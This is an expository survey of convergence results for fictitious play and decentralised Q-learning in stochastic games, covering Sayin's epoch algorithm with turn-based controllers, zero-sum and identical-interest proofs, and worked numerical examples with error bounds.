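If the players had settled on Bottom and Right in the last round at C, worth 1 to each, the row player would still mix evenly at Z one round earlier, but the column player would play Left with probability ⅝, and both would expect ¼. So the limit of learning at Z depends on which actions the players happen to settle on at C, even though the zero-sum game at Z has only one equilibrium for any given values of the next states. The theorem guarantees that beliefs reach some Nash distribution of the finite game, but two runs of the same algorithm may reach different ones.

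### Different payoffs in different states

In this example, the players are opponents at Z and partners at C. According to Sayin, earlier convergence theorems for fictitious play in stochastic games don't cover this case because they require the same type of stage payoffs in every state. Their proofs rely on properties of the whole game. In a zero-sum stochastic game, Shapley's iteration contracts, and in a game with identical interests, a value shared by all players rises almost monotonically. A game that mixes the two types has neither property.

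The backward induction does not depend on the type of game at the next state, because other states affect the stage game at s only through the values v_i^{m−1}(s′), one number for each player and state. These numbers may be opposite, equal or unrelated across players, and the rewriting removes the mismatch in each case. Convergence at s therefore depends only on the type of the stage payoffs at s and on s having a single controller.

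The same reasoning extends to stage payoffs that are only strategically equivalent to zero-sum or identical-interest ones. Suppose one player at Z also received a subsidy that depended on the opponent's action. The stage payoffs would no longer add to zero, but the subsidy could be handled the same way as the future term. In the 2023 paper, Sayin states a related result for stage payoffs that induce zero-sum or potential games. That result applies to a different learning rule, in which epochs have a fixed length and players see only their own payoffs. Sayin calls the turn-based controllers "switching controllers".

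The example would change little in the narrower class of games where the same player controls the transitions in every state, because the transitions at C do not depend on anyone's actions and the row player can therefore count as the controller there too. *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* (2022) covers this class and mentions applications to communications and to an inspector who travels between sites.

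### Different discount factors

Stage payoffs that add to zero do not make the whole game zero-sum unless the players discount the future equally. Suppose the row player's discount factor is 0.5 and the column player's is 0.9, and the column player pays the row player 1 now and gets 1.5 back in the next round. Each payment is zero-sum, but the row player values the exchange at 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25 and the column player values it at −1 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.35. Both gain, as with a loan between an impatient borrower and a patient lender, so their interests are not directly opposed. Shapley's argument for zero-sum games, which uses a single number for each state, therefore does not apply.

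Unequal discount factors cause no extra difficulty in Sayin's proof, because each player's factor appears only in that player's own future term, and the rewriting discards this term for everyone but the controller. Given the values of the next states, only the controller's discount factor affects how the players behave in the stage game at s.

In the example, with one round to come at Z, suppose the column player's discount factor rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the row player's stays at 0.5. The column player's payoffs in the bottom row rise from 2 and 0 to 2.8 and 0.8. Left still gives the column player 2 more than Right against Bottom, so the equilibrium remains p = ½ and q = ¾, and only the column player's expected payoff changes, from 0.5 to 0.9. If the row player's factor rises to 0.9 instead, Bottom becomes more attractive to the row player, and the column player has to choose Left with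 probability 0.95 to offset this.

A non-controller's patience can still matter indirectly. It affects the values that player carries back to earlier rounds, and those values influence the player's choices in any other state where the player controls the transition. In the 2023 paper, Sayin also allows one player to discount while the other cares only about the long-run average payoff. Over a finite number of rounds, both objectives are weighted sums of stage payoffs, so the same kind of backward induction handles them together.

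## What the turn-based theorem does and does not guarantee

The first version of Sayin's paper, from April 2022, claimed that learning converges in any game with turn-based controllers if the stage payoffs at each state form a game in which smoothed fictitious play converges. The corrected version covers only stage payoffs that are zero-sum or identical-interest at each state.

### The error in the first version

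The corrected version counts two games as strategically equivalent if each player's payoffs differ only by terms that player cannot influence. The first version instead let them differ by a function of the player's own action. Under that definition, the controller's future term does not affect equivalence, because it depends only on the controller's action. But a bonus on one of a player's own actions can change that player's best response, so the correction excludes such terms.

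Shapley's three-by-three game, in which the row player wants to match the column player's number and the column player wants to be one ahead, shows how the first claim fails. Add 2 to the row player's payoffs in the first row:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 3, 0 | 2, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The row player's payoff is now at least 2 in Row 1 and at most 1 in the other rows. Under the logit rule at any temperature below 1/6, the row player chooses Row 1 at least 99.7 per cent of the time, whatever the beliefs. The column player learns to respond with Column 2, and learning converges.

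Now let the row player control the transition. Row 1 leads to a state D, where the row player loses 4, and the other rows lead to a state E, where both players receive 0. Neither player has a choice at D or E, and both states lead back to the first one. Learning converges in the stage payoffs of all three states, so the first version's condition holds. But with a discount factor of ½, the row player's table one round before the end of an epoch includes a future loss of 2 for Row 1. This loss cancels the bonus, so the players face Shapley's original game.

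In that game, the only Nash distribution gives every action probability 1/3. If the row player favoured one number, the column player would favour the next, and the row player would then favour that one instead, so no number can be favoured in equilibrium. Linearising the learning dynamics at this point, by the method of Hofbauer and Hopkins, shows that small deviations grow at rate 1/(6τ) − 1. This rate is positive when the temperature τ is below 1/6, so the beliefs spiral away from the Nash distribution, which is the only point where they could settle.

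### Which stage payoffs survive the future term

The modified game converges on its own only because one row dominates the others, and a future term can cancel that dominance. Zero-sum and identical-interest games have a property that no such term can affect. In a two-player game, any two rows and two columns form a block, and each player's number for that block is the sum of their payoffs on one diagonal minus the sum on the other. If the column player's numbers are the same negative multiple of the row player's in every block, the game is zero-sum up to rescaling and terms that a player cannot influence. If they are the same positive multiple, the game is identical-interest in the same sense. Hofbauer and Hopkins use an equivalent condition.

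A bonus on one row cancels because it enters each sum that includes the row once with a plus and once with a minus. In Shapley's game, the sums for rows 1 and 2 with columns 1 and 2 are 2 for the row player and −1 for the column player. For the same rows with columns 2 and 3, they are −1 and 2. The column player's sum is −½ times the row player's in the first block and −2 times in the second. Because these multiples differ, the game fails the test with or without the bonus.

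Exact potential games also survive, although the corrected theorem does not mention them. This is an inference from its proof. Suppose the stage payoffs at a state have a potential Φ, so that each player's gain from changing only their own action equals the change in Φ. Let c be the controller and g_c(a_c) its future term. Then Φ(a) + g_c(a_c) is a potential for the whole stage game:

- If the controller changes its action, its payoff changes by the change in Φ plus the change in g_c.
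- If another player changes action, a_c stays the same, so every future term stays the same and that player's payoff changes by the change in Φ.

Smoothed fictitious play then converges as it does with identical interests, again provided the Nash distributions are isolated. Published theorems confirm parts of this. Sayin proved convergence in 2023 for two players and a different learning rule, and *Fictitious Play in Markov Games with Single Controller* has a corollary for a potential-like condition when one player controls every state.

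The potential has to be exact, or exact up to a positive scale for each player. The modified game above is only a generalised ordinal potential game, meaning that every sequence of moves that each raise the mover's payoff must end, which here can happen only at Row 1 and Column 2. A generalised ordinal potential determines the direction of each gain but not its size, so adding a future term can reverse the direction.

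Supermodular stage payoffs also remain supermodular, again by inference, because the definition concerns how the advantage of a higher action varies with the other players' actions, and a future term from a single controller does not change that. The resulting guarantee is weaker in general, since Hofbauer and Sandholm show that almost all solutions of the differential equation converge in supermodular games, whereas all of them converge in zero-sum games.

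The error in the first version does not affect the result when there are two players with two actions each. There is only one block, so the column player's number is always a multiple of the row player's unless one of them is zero. If a player's number is zero, that player's preference does not depend on the opponent, and convergence is immediate. Under the logit rule, a two-by-two game also has only finitely many Nash distributions. The backward induction therefore works for any stage payoffs, including a prisoner's dilemma at one state and matching pennies at another.

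### Convergence at a fixed distance from the end

The theorem fixes m, the number of rounds left in the epoch, and lets the number of epochs grow. It cannot give a time by which beliefs at every m are close to their limits, because every epoch adds a new value of m. In round ℓ of any epoch, players have encountered the same m exactly ℓ − 1 times before, spread over all the states. They therefore have no more experience with the current m in the tenth round of epoch 1,000 than in the tenth round of epoch 20.

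These inexperienced rounds become a small share of play as the epochs lengthen. Whether play in the remaining rounds is close to equilibrium depends on how many encounters each m requires, which the theorem does not bound. Learning with m rounds to come cannot finish until the values with m − 1 rounds to come have settled. The theorem would still hold if the required number doubled with each additional round, starting from one, but then only the last ten rounds of epoch 1,000 would have settled.

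Experience also accumulates slowly. Epoch t ends after t(t + 1)/2 rounds, so after 10,000 rounds the players are in epoch 141 and have played the last round of an epoch 140 times. If the game has ten states and the players visit them equally often, they have played a last round 14 times in each state. A frequency estimated from 14 tosses of a fair coin has a standard error of 13 percentage points. A method with one stage game per state would have had about 1,000 visits to each state.

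Memory use grows with the number of epochs, because the players keep a separate table for every state and every m. In a two-player game with ten states and three actions per player, a player in epoch 141 stores 141 × 10 × 9 = 12,690 estimated payoffs, more than the number of rounds played.

The limiting strategies need not settle as m grows, so they may not give a stationary strategy for long horizons. In the example with states Z and C, where the players compete at Z and coordinate at C, they settled only under the assumption that the players reach the same equilibrium at C for every m, which learning does not ensure. The game returns to Z whatever the players do at C, so their incentives at C are the same for every m, and each m is an independent run of the same learning process. At a low temperature, each run has some chance of ending near Top and Left and some chance of ending near Bottom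 and Right. Over infinitely many values of m, both outcomes almost surely occur infinitely often, so the strategies at C have no limit as the horizon grows. In some general-sum games, the limits cycle with the horizon even without this randomness.

### What a finite horizon costs

A player loses little by ignoring the distant future. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the payoffs after the first 66 rounds are worth at most 0.9^66/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.01, out of a possible total of 10.

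That calculation concerns a single player's payoffs. For an equilibrium, one also has to ask what a player could gain by deviating while the others follow their finite-horizon strategies forever. Sayin answered this in 2023 for players who repeat episodes of a fixed length M and use an equilibrium of the M-round game in each. Within an episode, a deviating player gains nothing, by the definition of equilibrium. The player could still steer the game towards a state in which it is better to start the next episode. This gains at most δ, the difference in value between the best and worst starting states, and the gain comes M rounds later. Adding up these gains over all later episodes and converting the sum to a per-round average gives a bound of

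δ (1 − γ) γ^M / (1 − γ^M).

With payoffs between 0 and 1, δ is at most (1 − γ^M)/(1 − γ), so the bound is at most γ^M. For γ = 0.9 and M = 66, this is about 0.001 per round. For a player who cares about the long-run average payoff, the bound is instead δ/M, which shrinks much more slowly as the episode gets longer.

The bound applies at the start of an episode, and a player may gain much more by deviating near the end. In the last round at Z, both players mix evenly because they count only the matching pennies payoffs. If a long new episode is about to begin, its starting values are about 0.8 at Z and 2.4 at C, so the row player would gain 0.4 by choosing Bottom, which leads to C. Discounting makes this gain negligible when it is valued at the start of the current episode.

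The bound also does not carry over directly to epochs of growing length. At a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten rounds of an epoch account for 65 per cent of the weight in an infinite discounted sum, and the players have practised those rounds least. Episodes of fixed length avoid this problem. In a million rounds, players with 66-round episodes reach each position in the episode about 15,000 times. That is more than ten times as often as players with growing epochs reach the last round, the one they practise most.

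### The temperature

Neither the theorem's requirement of isolated Nash distributions nor the smoothness that Hofbauer and Sandholm require in identical-interest games rules out a low temperature, since the logit rule is smooth at every temperature. Near-equilibrium play calls for a low temperature because, as the 2023 paper shows, a smoothed best response among n actions can earn up to τ log n less than the best action. With two actions and a temperature of 0.1, this bound is 0.069 a round, about seventy times the 0.001 error from a 66-round horizon. The two would be equal at a temperature of about 0.0014.

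At such a temperature, players almost never try an action that looks inferior. The odds of choosing an action that seems worse by 0.1 over the better one are about e^(−71). Formally, the game still visits every state infinitely often, as the theorem requires. But if a state can be reached only through such an action, the players will not reach it in any practical length of play, and their beliefs at that state will stay at their starting values.

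### The shared clock and later algorithms

Backward induction needs a round in which every player's table is fixed, and that round exists only if the players' epochs end together. If Ann's epochs end one round before Bob's, then in her last round Bob's table still includes the value of his final round. By that final round Ann has started a new epoch, so its value depends on how she plays at the start of an epoch, which depends on her estimates for all her later rounds, including her last. No round's game is therefore independent of the others. Sayin lists players with different epoch lengths as a problem for future work.

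The 2022 paper also sketches three other extensions:

- A cap on the epoch length would limit memory, at the price of a permanent approximation error.
- Players who do not know the transition probabilities could learn from the states they observe, provided that the squares of the step sizes β_c have a finite sum.
- Players who cannot see their opponents' actions could use individual Q-learning, a rule that David Leslie and Edmund Collins published in 2005 for one-state games.

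Sayin carried out all three for two players in the 2023 paper. For each state and position in the episode, a player keeps an estimate of what each of their own actions earns. After each round, the player moves the estimate for the chosen action towards the payoff received plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. The player divides the step size by the probability of having chosen that action, up to a maximum step of 1. With a base step of 0.01, for example, the estimate for an action of probability 0.02 moves halfway to its target. Rarely chosen actions thus get larger updates, so on average all the estimates move at the same rate. In the long run, they match what a player with beliefs about the opponent would calculate, and the proof proceeds as for smoothed fictitious play.

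This version does not always need turn-based controllers to converge. If both players have the same discount factor and all states are zero-sum, or all are identical-interest, the future terms are also opposite or identical, so the stage games keep their type even when both players influence the transitions. The players must still share a clock, but a fixed episode length makes this easier, as when people plan by the week. The episode length must also have no common factor greater than 1 with the length of some cycle in the game. In the example with D and E, the game is in the first state every second round, so that state would always fall at the same positions in 66-round episodes but would eventually fall at every position in 67-round episodes.

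*Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Donmez, Unlu and Sayin, 2023) removes the need for the clock by using epochs only in the proof. Each player occasionally revises an action by a smoothed best response to the others' latest actions in the same state. The step sizes shrink, so the Q-functions barely change within an epoch, and the proof compares actual play with a hypothetical process in which they stay fixed. The method converges approximately to the best joint strategy in identical-interest games. The paper also proves convergence for potential stage payoffs when a single player controls all transitions. The players still need to observe one another's actions.

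More recently, Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026) removed that requirement too in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*. Each player learns only from its own payoffs, using a fast estimate that responds to recent rewards and a slow one that approximates long-run values. They prove convergence to approximate equilibria in two-player zero-sum games and in identical-interest games with any number of players. Unlike the epoch algorithm's theorem, this result requires the same type of payoffs in every state.

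## Convergence proofs for zero-sum stochastic games

Sayin's epoch algorithm works for games that mix zero-sum and identical-interest states, but a single player must control each transition, and the players learn strategies only for finite games. If every state is zero-sum and both players have the same discount factor, neither restriction is needed, and learners can reach a stationary equilibrium of the infinite game.

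Who controls the transitions no longer matters because, as explained for Sayin's 2023 rule, the players' future terms cancel and every stage game stays zero-sum. This cancellation requires the players to agree on the value of each state, but learners who estimate these values separately usually disagree. Most of the work in the proofs is handling that disagreement.

### Shapley's contraction argument

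A zero-sum one-round game has a single value, which the row player receives in every equilibrium, and small changes in the payoffs change it only slightly. General-sum games have no such value. Suppose two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 + k and the other player gets 0. With k = −0.01, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. With k = 0.01, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, so raising the lone defector's payoff by 0.02 cuts the best equilibrium payoff from 2 to 1.

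In a zero-sum game, changing every payoff by at most d changes the value by at most d. Let A be a table of payoffs to the row player with value v, and let B be a table whose entries differ from A's by at most d. The row player has a strategy that earns at least v in A against every column. Its payoff against any column is a weighted average of that column's entries, so it changes by at most d between A and B. The strategy therefore earns at least v − d in B against every column, so the value of B is at least v − d. Swapping A and B shows that the value of B is at most v + d.

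Suppose two sets of guesses about the values of the states differ by at most e in any state. The resulting stage payoffs differ by γ times an average of those differences, weighted by the transition probabilities, and so by at most γe. By the previous step, the values of the stage games also differ by at most γe. This bound holds whichever players' actions determine the transition probabilities.

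Each pass of Shapley's update therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Two different solutions cannot exist, because one pass would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

In Raghavan's two-state example, no payoff exceeds 3 and the discount factor is ½, so the row player's discounted total in state 1 lies between 0 and 6. The table shows the update starting from 0 and from 6.

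| Passes | Starting from 0 | Starting from 6 | Difference | Guaranteed maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 2.400 | 1.650 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 1.444 | 0.467 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.043 | 1.177 | 0.134 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.063 | 1.101 | 0.039 | 0.375 |

Raising payoffs never lowers the value of a zero-sum game, so the true value, 1.070, always lies between the two sequences.

### Learning with a shared estimate

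Each pass of Shapley's update requires solving one game per state, usually by linear programming. Two-timescale learning avoids this by updating the value estimates so slowly that simple best responses bring the players' payoffs at each state close to the value of the current stage game. Moving the estimates towards these payoffs is then approximately Shapley's update.

Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020), in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, turned this idea into a continuous-time process. Let u_s be a single estimate, shared by both players, of the value of state s to the row player, and let F_s be the row player's expected payoff in the stage game at s under the current strategies. If x_s is a player's strategy at s and b_s the best response to the opponent's current strategy, then

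du_s/dt = (F_s − u_s)/t and dx_s/dt = b_s − x_s.

Strategies adjust at a constant rate, while u_s is a running average that moves more and more slowly. All states update at all times, and each player knows the other's mixed strategy.

The proof tracks the energy of each stage game, which is the payoff the row player could get by best responding minus the payoff the row player would get if the column player best responded instead. The game's value and F_s both lie between these two payoffs, so they differ by at most the energy. In a game with fixed payoffs, the energy w satisfies dw/dt = −w and decays exponentially, a result that *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) traces to Christopher Harris in 1998. Here the payoffs drift, which adds a term of at most a constant divided by t to the equation. The energy still goes to zero, so each u_s eventually moves towards the value of its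 stage game.

The value of each stage game changes because it depends on the estimates at other states. Let G be the largest gap between any estimate u_s and the value of its stage game. Once the energy is negligible, the estimate with this gap moves toward its stage game's value at speed G/t, and no other estimate moves faster. By Shapley's argument, that value moves at most γ times as fast as the fastest estimate, so G shrinks at a rate of at least (1 − γ)G/t. The estimates therefore converge to the true values, and the strategies approach the set of stationary equilibria.

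Leslie and colleagues also state that the error in the estimates is at most a constant divided by t, which is false. In a game with one state, one action per player and payoff r, the error shrinks exactly as t^(−(1−γ)), so with γ = 0.9, reducing it tenfold requires multiplying t by ten billion. The last inequality in their proof gives a power of t that depends on γ, not 1/t. The convergence result still holds.

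In a second version, the players move through the game, staying in each state for a random length of time. They play best responses to their beliefs and update beliefs only at the current state. The game must be able to move from any state to any other in one step, whatever the players do. For any tolerance μ and any sufficiently late time T, the estimates and beliefs stay within μ of equilibrium from time μT to time T with probability above 1 − μ. This is weaker than almost sure convergence because it allows rare departures later on.

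A third version of the dynamic raises the discount factor towards 1 during learning, so that the estimates converge to the value for extremely patient players. The discount factor must change even more slowly than the estimates. Leslie and colleagues set it to 1 − c/log t for a constant c, so if it reaches 0.9 at time T, it reaches 0.99 at time T¹⁰.

### Fictitious play with separate estimates

Assuming that players share an estimate is convenient but unnatural when they are opponents. *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, 2020) lets each player keep their own. For every state, each player stores a belief about the opponent's strategy and a table Q_i(s, a) of estimated payoffs. At the current state s, the player plays any best response to the belief, using Q_i(s, ·) as the payoff table. The player then updates the belief and the table as in the epoch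 algorithm, with step sizes α_c and β_c after c visits. The table's target uses v_i(s′), the most that player i expects to earn at the next state s′, given the current belief and table. Unlike the epoch algorithm, this one has a single table per state, no shared clock and no smoothing.

Each player assumes they will best respond, so both can be optimistic at the same time. After the first three rounds of matching pennies in the earlier table, the row player expects ⅓ from playing tails. The column player has seen only heads and expects 1 from playing tails. Their expected payoffs add to 4/3, although the game is zero-sum. If an action at an earlier state always leads to this one and γ = ½, the players' future terms for that action add to ⅔. The stage game at the earlier state is then not zero-sum, and it need not be of any type for which fictitious play converges.

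The mismatch never arises if the players share an estimate. It also would not arise if they started from opposite tables and both valued each state at the expected payoff under both beliefs, but then each player would need a belief about their own behaviour. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar instead show that the mismatch disappears.

### Why the mismatch disappears

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that must fall along every path of a process until the process reaches some target set. Hold the tables Q_1 and Q_2 at one state fixed for the moment. Let h_1 and h_2 be the payoffs that the players expect from best responding, and let b be the pair of best responses. As beliefs drift towards b, h_1 changes at the rate Q_1(b) − h_1, and h_2 at the rate Q_2(b) − h_2. Adding these gives

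d(h_1 + h_2)/dt = −(h_1 + h_2) + Q_1(b) + Q_2(b).

In a zero-sum game the last two terms cancel and h_1 + h_2 decays to zero, which is Harris's result. Otherwise, let M be the largest absolute value of Q_1 + Q_2 in any cell. The last two terms then add to at most M, so h_1 + h_2 falls whenever it is above M. The Lyapunov function is the excess of h_1 + h_2 over λM, or zero if there is no excess. Here λ is greater than 1, which ensures a strict fall, but small enough that γλ < 1.

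The sum h_1 + h_2 is also at least −M, because a best response earns at least as much as the strategy the opponent expects. So in the long run, the players' combined expectation at each state is at most λ times the mismatch in their tables there, plus a vanishing error.

The stage payoffs cancel, so when the players update their table entries for a, the sum Q_1(s, a) + Q_2(s, a) moves towards γ Σ p(s′ | s, a)(v_1(s′) + v_2(s′)). This target is at most γλ times the largest mismatch at any state. With γ = 0.8 and λ = 1.1, a mismatch of 1 eventually drops to about 0.88, then 0.77, and so on towards zero. The argument does not depend on who controls the transitions.

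Once the mismatch is gone, each v_i(s) approaches the value of the stage game at s. The table update then becomes Shapley's update with a vanishing error, so his contraction argument applies.

If the stage payoffs r_1 and r_2 always sum to within d of zero, each player's table ends up within d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²) of the table for a player whose opponent only tries to minimize that player's payoff. At γ = 0.8 this bound is about 56d, so a discrepancy of 0.01 in the stage payoffs could leave an error of up to 0.56.

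### Conditions and the form of the limit

As in the epoch algorithm, both step sizes must tend to zero while their sums diverge. For two-timescale learning, β_c/α_c must also tend to zero. In their numerical example, Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar use α_c = (1 + c)^(−0.51) and β_c = 1/(1 + c). The belief step α_c is then about ten times the table step β_c after 100 visits to a state, and about ninety times after 10,000.

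Every state must also be visited infinitely often with probability one. This can fail without smoothing, because players may never choose the action that leads to some state. The condition holds if every transition has positive probability under every action profile. It fails in Raghavan's example, where play eventually enters state 2 and stays there, so players stop learning about state 1.

Under these conditions, the tables converge almost surely to the true Q-functions, which are the same in every equilibrium. According to the theorem, the beliefs also converge to a particular stationary equilibrium, but the proof shows only that they approach the set of equilibria. For example, if all payoffs are zero, every strategy is a best response, so players can alternate between two actions in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The frequencies of these actions then swing between about ⅓ and ⅔ forever.

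Later work relaxes the separation of timescales. Baudin and Laraki's procedures also converge in zero-sum games but restrict the relative speeds much less (*Best-Response Dynamics and Fictitious Play in Identical-Interest and Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, 2021). Their smoothed variant still needs quite different proofs for zero-sum and identical-interest payoffs (*Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions*, 2022).

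### Players with less information

The results so far assume that each player knows their own payoff function and the transition probabilities, sees the opponent's actions, and follows the same rule as the opponent. *Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) and *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Arslantas, Yuceel and colleagues, 2023) weaken these assumptions. The table compares their results with those for fictitious play. In every case, players also observe the current state.

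| Learning rule | What a player knows or sees | Condition on the game | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-timescale fictitious play | own payoff function, transition probabilities, opponent's actions | every state recurs forever | exact |
| Model-free fictitious play | payoffs received, opponent's actions | every state recurs forever | approximate |
| Decentralised Q-learning, temperature stays positive | payoffs received | some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other | approximate |
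| Decentralised Q-learning, temperature falls to zero | payoffs received | every sequence of actions can do so, within a fixed number of rounds | exact |
| Mixed rules | may differ between players | similar reachability conditions and a small discount factor | exact without smoothing, otherwise approximate |

In model-free fictitious play, a player who does not know the transition probabilities uses the observed next state as a sample. The player updates only the entry for the action profile just played, moving it towards the payoff received plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Each player takes a random action with a small probability ε so that all the entries are reached.

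Some entries then update very rarely. In the example of Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, each player has four actions and ε = 0.02, so a profile that neither player wants may come up only once in 40,000 visits to the state. When it does, its count is low, so its step size is still large. The step sizes must therefore satisfy a stronger separation condition, under which even these late steps eventually become small relative to the belief steps. The squares of both step sizes must also have finite sums.

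The errors in the tables are eventually at most εD(1 + γ)/(1 − γ)², where D is the sum of the players' largest absolute payoffs divided by 1 − γ. This bound is proportional to ε but can be very loose. With payoffs between −1 and 1, γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.02, it equals 9, although no discounted total can exceed 5 in absolute value. For the bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.1, ε would have to be about 0.0002. Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar note that reducing ε at a suitable rate during learning can lead to an exact equilibrium.

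### Players who see only their own payoffs

In decentralised Q-learning, a player does not see the opponent's actions and need not know that an opponent exists. The player cannot form beliefs about the opponent's play or fill in a table over action profiles, so for each state they keep an estimate q_i(s, a_i) for each of their own actions and an estimate v_i(s) of the state's value. After each round, the player updates the estimate for the chosen action, dividing the step size by the probability of choosing it, as in Sayin's later episodic algorithm. The value estimate moves more slowly, towards the expected payoff of the player's own smoothed best response.

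The estimates q_i indirectly reflect the opponent's strategy, because if that strategy and the state values stayed fixed, the average payoff from each action would equal its expected payoff against the strategy. The proof by Sayin, Zhang and colleagues uses a single Lyapunov function to show that two discrepancies vanish in the limit. The first is the gap between the q_i and what a player with beliefs about the opponent would calculate, and the second is the implied stage games' deviation from zero-sum.

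If the temperature approaches a positive number τ, the value estimates end up within a multiple of τ of the equilibrium values. The multiple is about 33 in the paper's first simulated example, which has three actions per player, payoffs between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.6, so the error is at most about 0.007 when τ = 0.0002. The guarantee for strategies is weaker. It applies to weighted averages of the smoothed best responses over time, and allows a player to gain up to about 0.05 by deviating.

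Convergence to the exact values requires the temperature to fall to zero, but no faster than in proportion to 1/log c after c visits. If it fell faster, some actions would become so rare that dividing by their probabilities would make the learning steps uncontrollably large. The players also stop exploring as the temperature falls, so the game must keep returning to every state whatever they do. In the paper's example, the temperature starts at 0.07 and takes about 10^98 visits to a state to halve. At 0.07, the bound for a fixed temperature allows an error of 2.3 in values that cannot exceed 2.5. Actual errors may be much smaller, but the guarantee of exact convergence in the limit has little bearing on any practical run.

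These rules also adapt to weak opponents because they do not assume a zero-sum game. If an opponent keeps to a stationary strategy that uses every action, a decentralised Q-learner's estimates approach the value of a best response, up to the same kind of temperature error. Minimax-Q, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994 as a sampled version of Shapley's update, lacks this property because its players solve each stage game for equilibrium instead of exploiting a predictable opponent.

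The actor-dual-critic method also belongs to this group. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) bounds how much play a related rule needs.

### Players who learn differently

All these theorems assume that both players use the same rule with the same step sizes, though opponents have no particular reason to. Arslantas and colleagues let one player best respond exactly while the other smooths, and let one know the model while the other learns from payoffs. A player may also see the opponent's action only in some rounds, at random, for example because messages get lost. Players who do not know the model or cannot see the opponent's action must smooth so that they keep trying all their actions.

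Suppose the ratio of the players' step sizes for the faster updates tends to d, where 0 < d ≤ 1. In a one-state zero-sum game, any mixture of these rules converges for every such d. The proof compensates for the players' different speeds by weighting their gaps differently in the Lyapunov function.

With several states, the theorem requires γ < d/2. The unequal weights loosen the bound on the players' combined expectation by a factor of 1/d. Allowing the slower value updates to run at unrelated speeds loosens it by another factor of 2, because an error in one player's estimate no longer has to match the other's. The mismatch argument therefore works only if 2γ/d < 1, whereas for identical players it requires only γ < 1.

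This restriction is severe. If one player's steps are twice as large as the other's, γ must be below ¼, so the current round carries more than three quarters of the weight in the discounted total. Even with equal step sizes, γ must be below ½. The condition is sufficient for convergence, but the proof does not establish whether learning can fail to converge when it does not hold.

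## Convergence proofs for identical-interest stochastic games

Shapley's contraction argument does not cover identical-interest stochastic games, because it requires every stage game to have a single value, and a common-payoff game can have several equilibria with different values. Learning can still converge, because a player who best responds to a common payoff tends to raise it for everyone. With several states, the difficulty is keeping the players' estimates of future value close enough for this to remain true.

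### Why the contraction fails

Both players receive the number in the cell they choose:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 |

This is the game played at state C in the earlier example. Its three equilibria are worth 2, 1 and ⅔. Suppose it is the only state and the discount factor is ½. Adding the discounted value of future play, ½v, to every cell leaves the equilibria unchanged, so v must satisfy v = 2 + ½v, v = 1 + ½v or v = ⅔ + ½v. The solutions are 4, 2 and 4/3, so the condition on v does not define a contraction, which would have exactly one solution.

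Choosing the equilibrium that learning reaches does not help, because a small change in the payoffs can change which equilibrium that is. Let x be the payoff at Top and Left, and let each player start by believing that the other will choose their first action with probability 0.3. The first action is then worth 0.3x and the second 0.7. If x = 2.33, both players choose the second action, their beliefs shift further toward it, and they end up with 1 per round. If x = 2.34, they end up with 2.34 per round. The value changes by 1.34 when one payoff changes by 0.01, but Shapley's argument requires it to change by at most 0.01.

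### Estimates that almost never fall

Baudin and Laraki replace the contraction with an argument about direction. They keep the continuous-time process of Leslie and colleagues, with its shared value estimate u_s and expected stage-game payoff F_s for each state, but let the estimates move at other speeds:

du_s/dt = α(t)(F_s − u_s),

where the speed α(t) never increases but has an infinite total over time.

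F_s changes with the players' beliefs and with the estimates at other states. Changes in beliefs can only raise it, since each player's best response raises the common payoff. Changes in the estimates can lower it, but the estimate at a state s′ falls only when it exceeds F_{s′}. Let W be the largest such excess in any state. No estimate falls faster than αW, so no F_s falls faster than γαW. In the state with the largest excess, the estimate falls at speed αW, so the excess shrinks at a speed of at least (1 − γ)αW.

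All the later falls of an estimate therefore add up to at most W/(1 − γ). For example, with a single state, a constant payoff of 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and an initial estimate of 20, F = 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19, so W = 1 and the estimate can fall by at most 10. It falls by exactly 10, to the true value.

As W tends to zero, any remaining falls in the estimate become negligible. A bounded estimate must then converge, because to keep oscillating it would need a new fall to undo every rise. Discounting still limits errors, but only downward ones.

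This also explains why the players can update their strategies and estimates at the same speed. With identical interests, best responses move F_s in a useful direction from the start, whereas the zero-sum proofs require the estimates to change more slowly than the strategies.

### Why the proofs add up many steps

In discrete time, a single round can lower the expected payoff because the players move simultaneously. Suppose two players with two actions each receive 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and each believes that the other is equally likely to choose either action. Both are indifferent, so they may choose different actions. If they do, a belief step of size α moves the believed probability of the first action to ½ + α/2 for one player and ½ − α/2 for the other, and the expected payoff under the beliefs drops from ½ to ½ − α²/2.

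The drop in any round of this game is at most α²/2. If α = 1/k in round k, the drops from round 100 onwards add up to at most about 0.005. These drops are the errors of order 1/k² in Monderer and Shapley's proof for one-state games.

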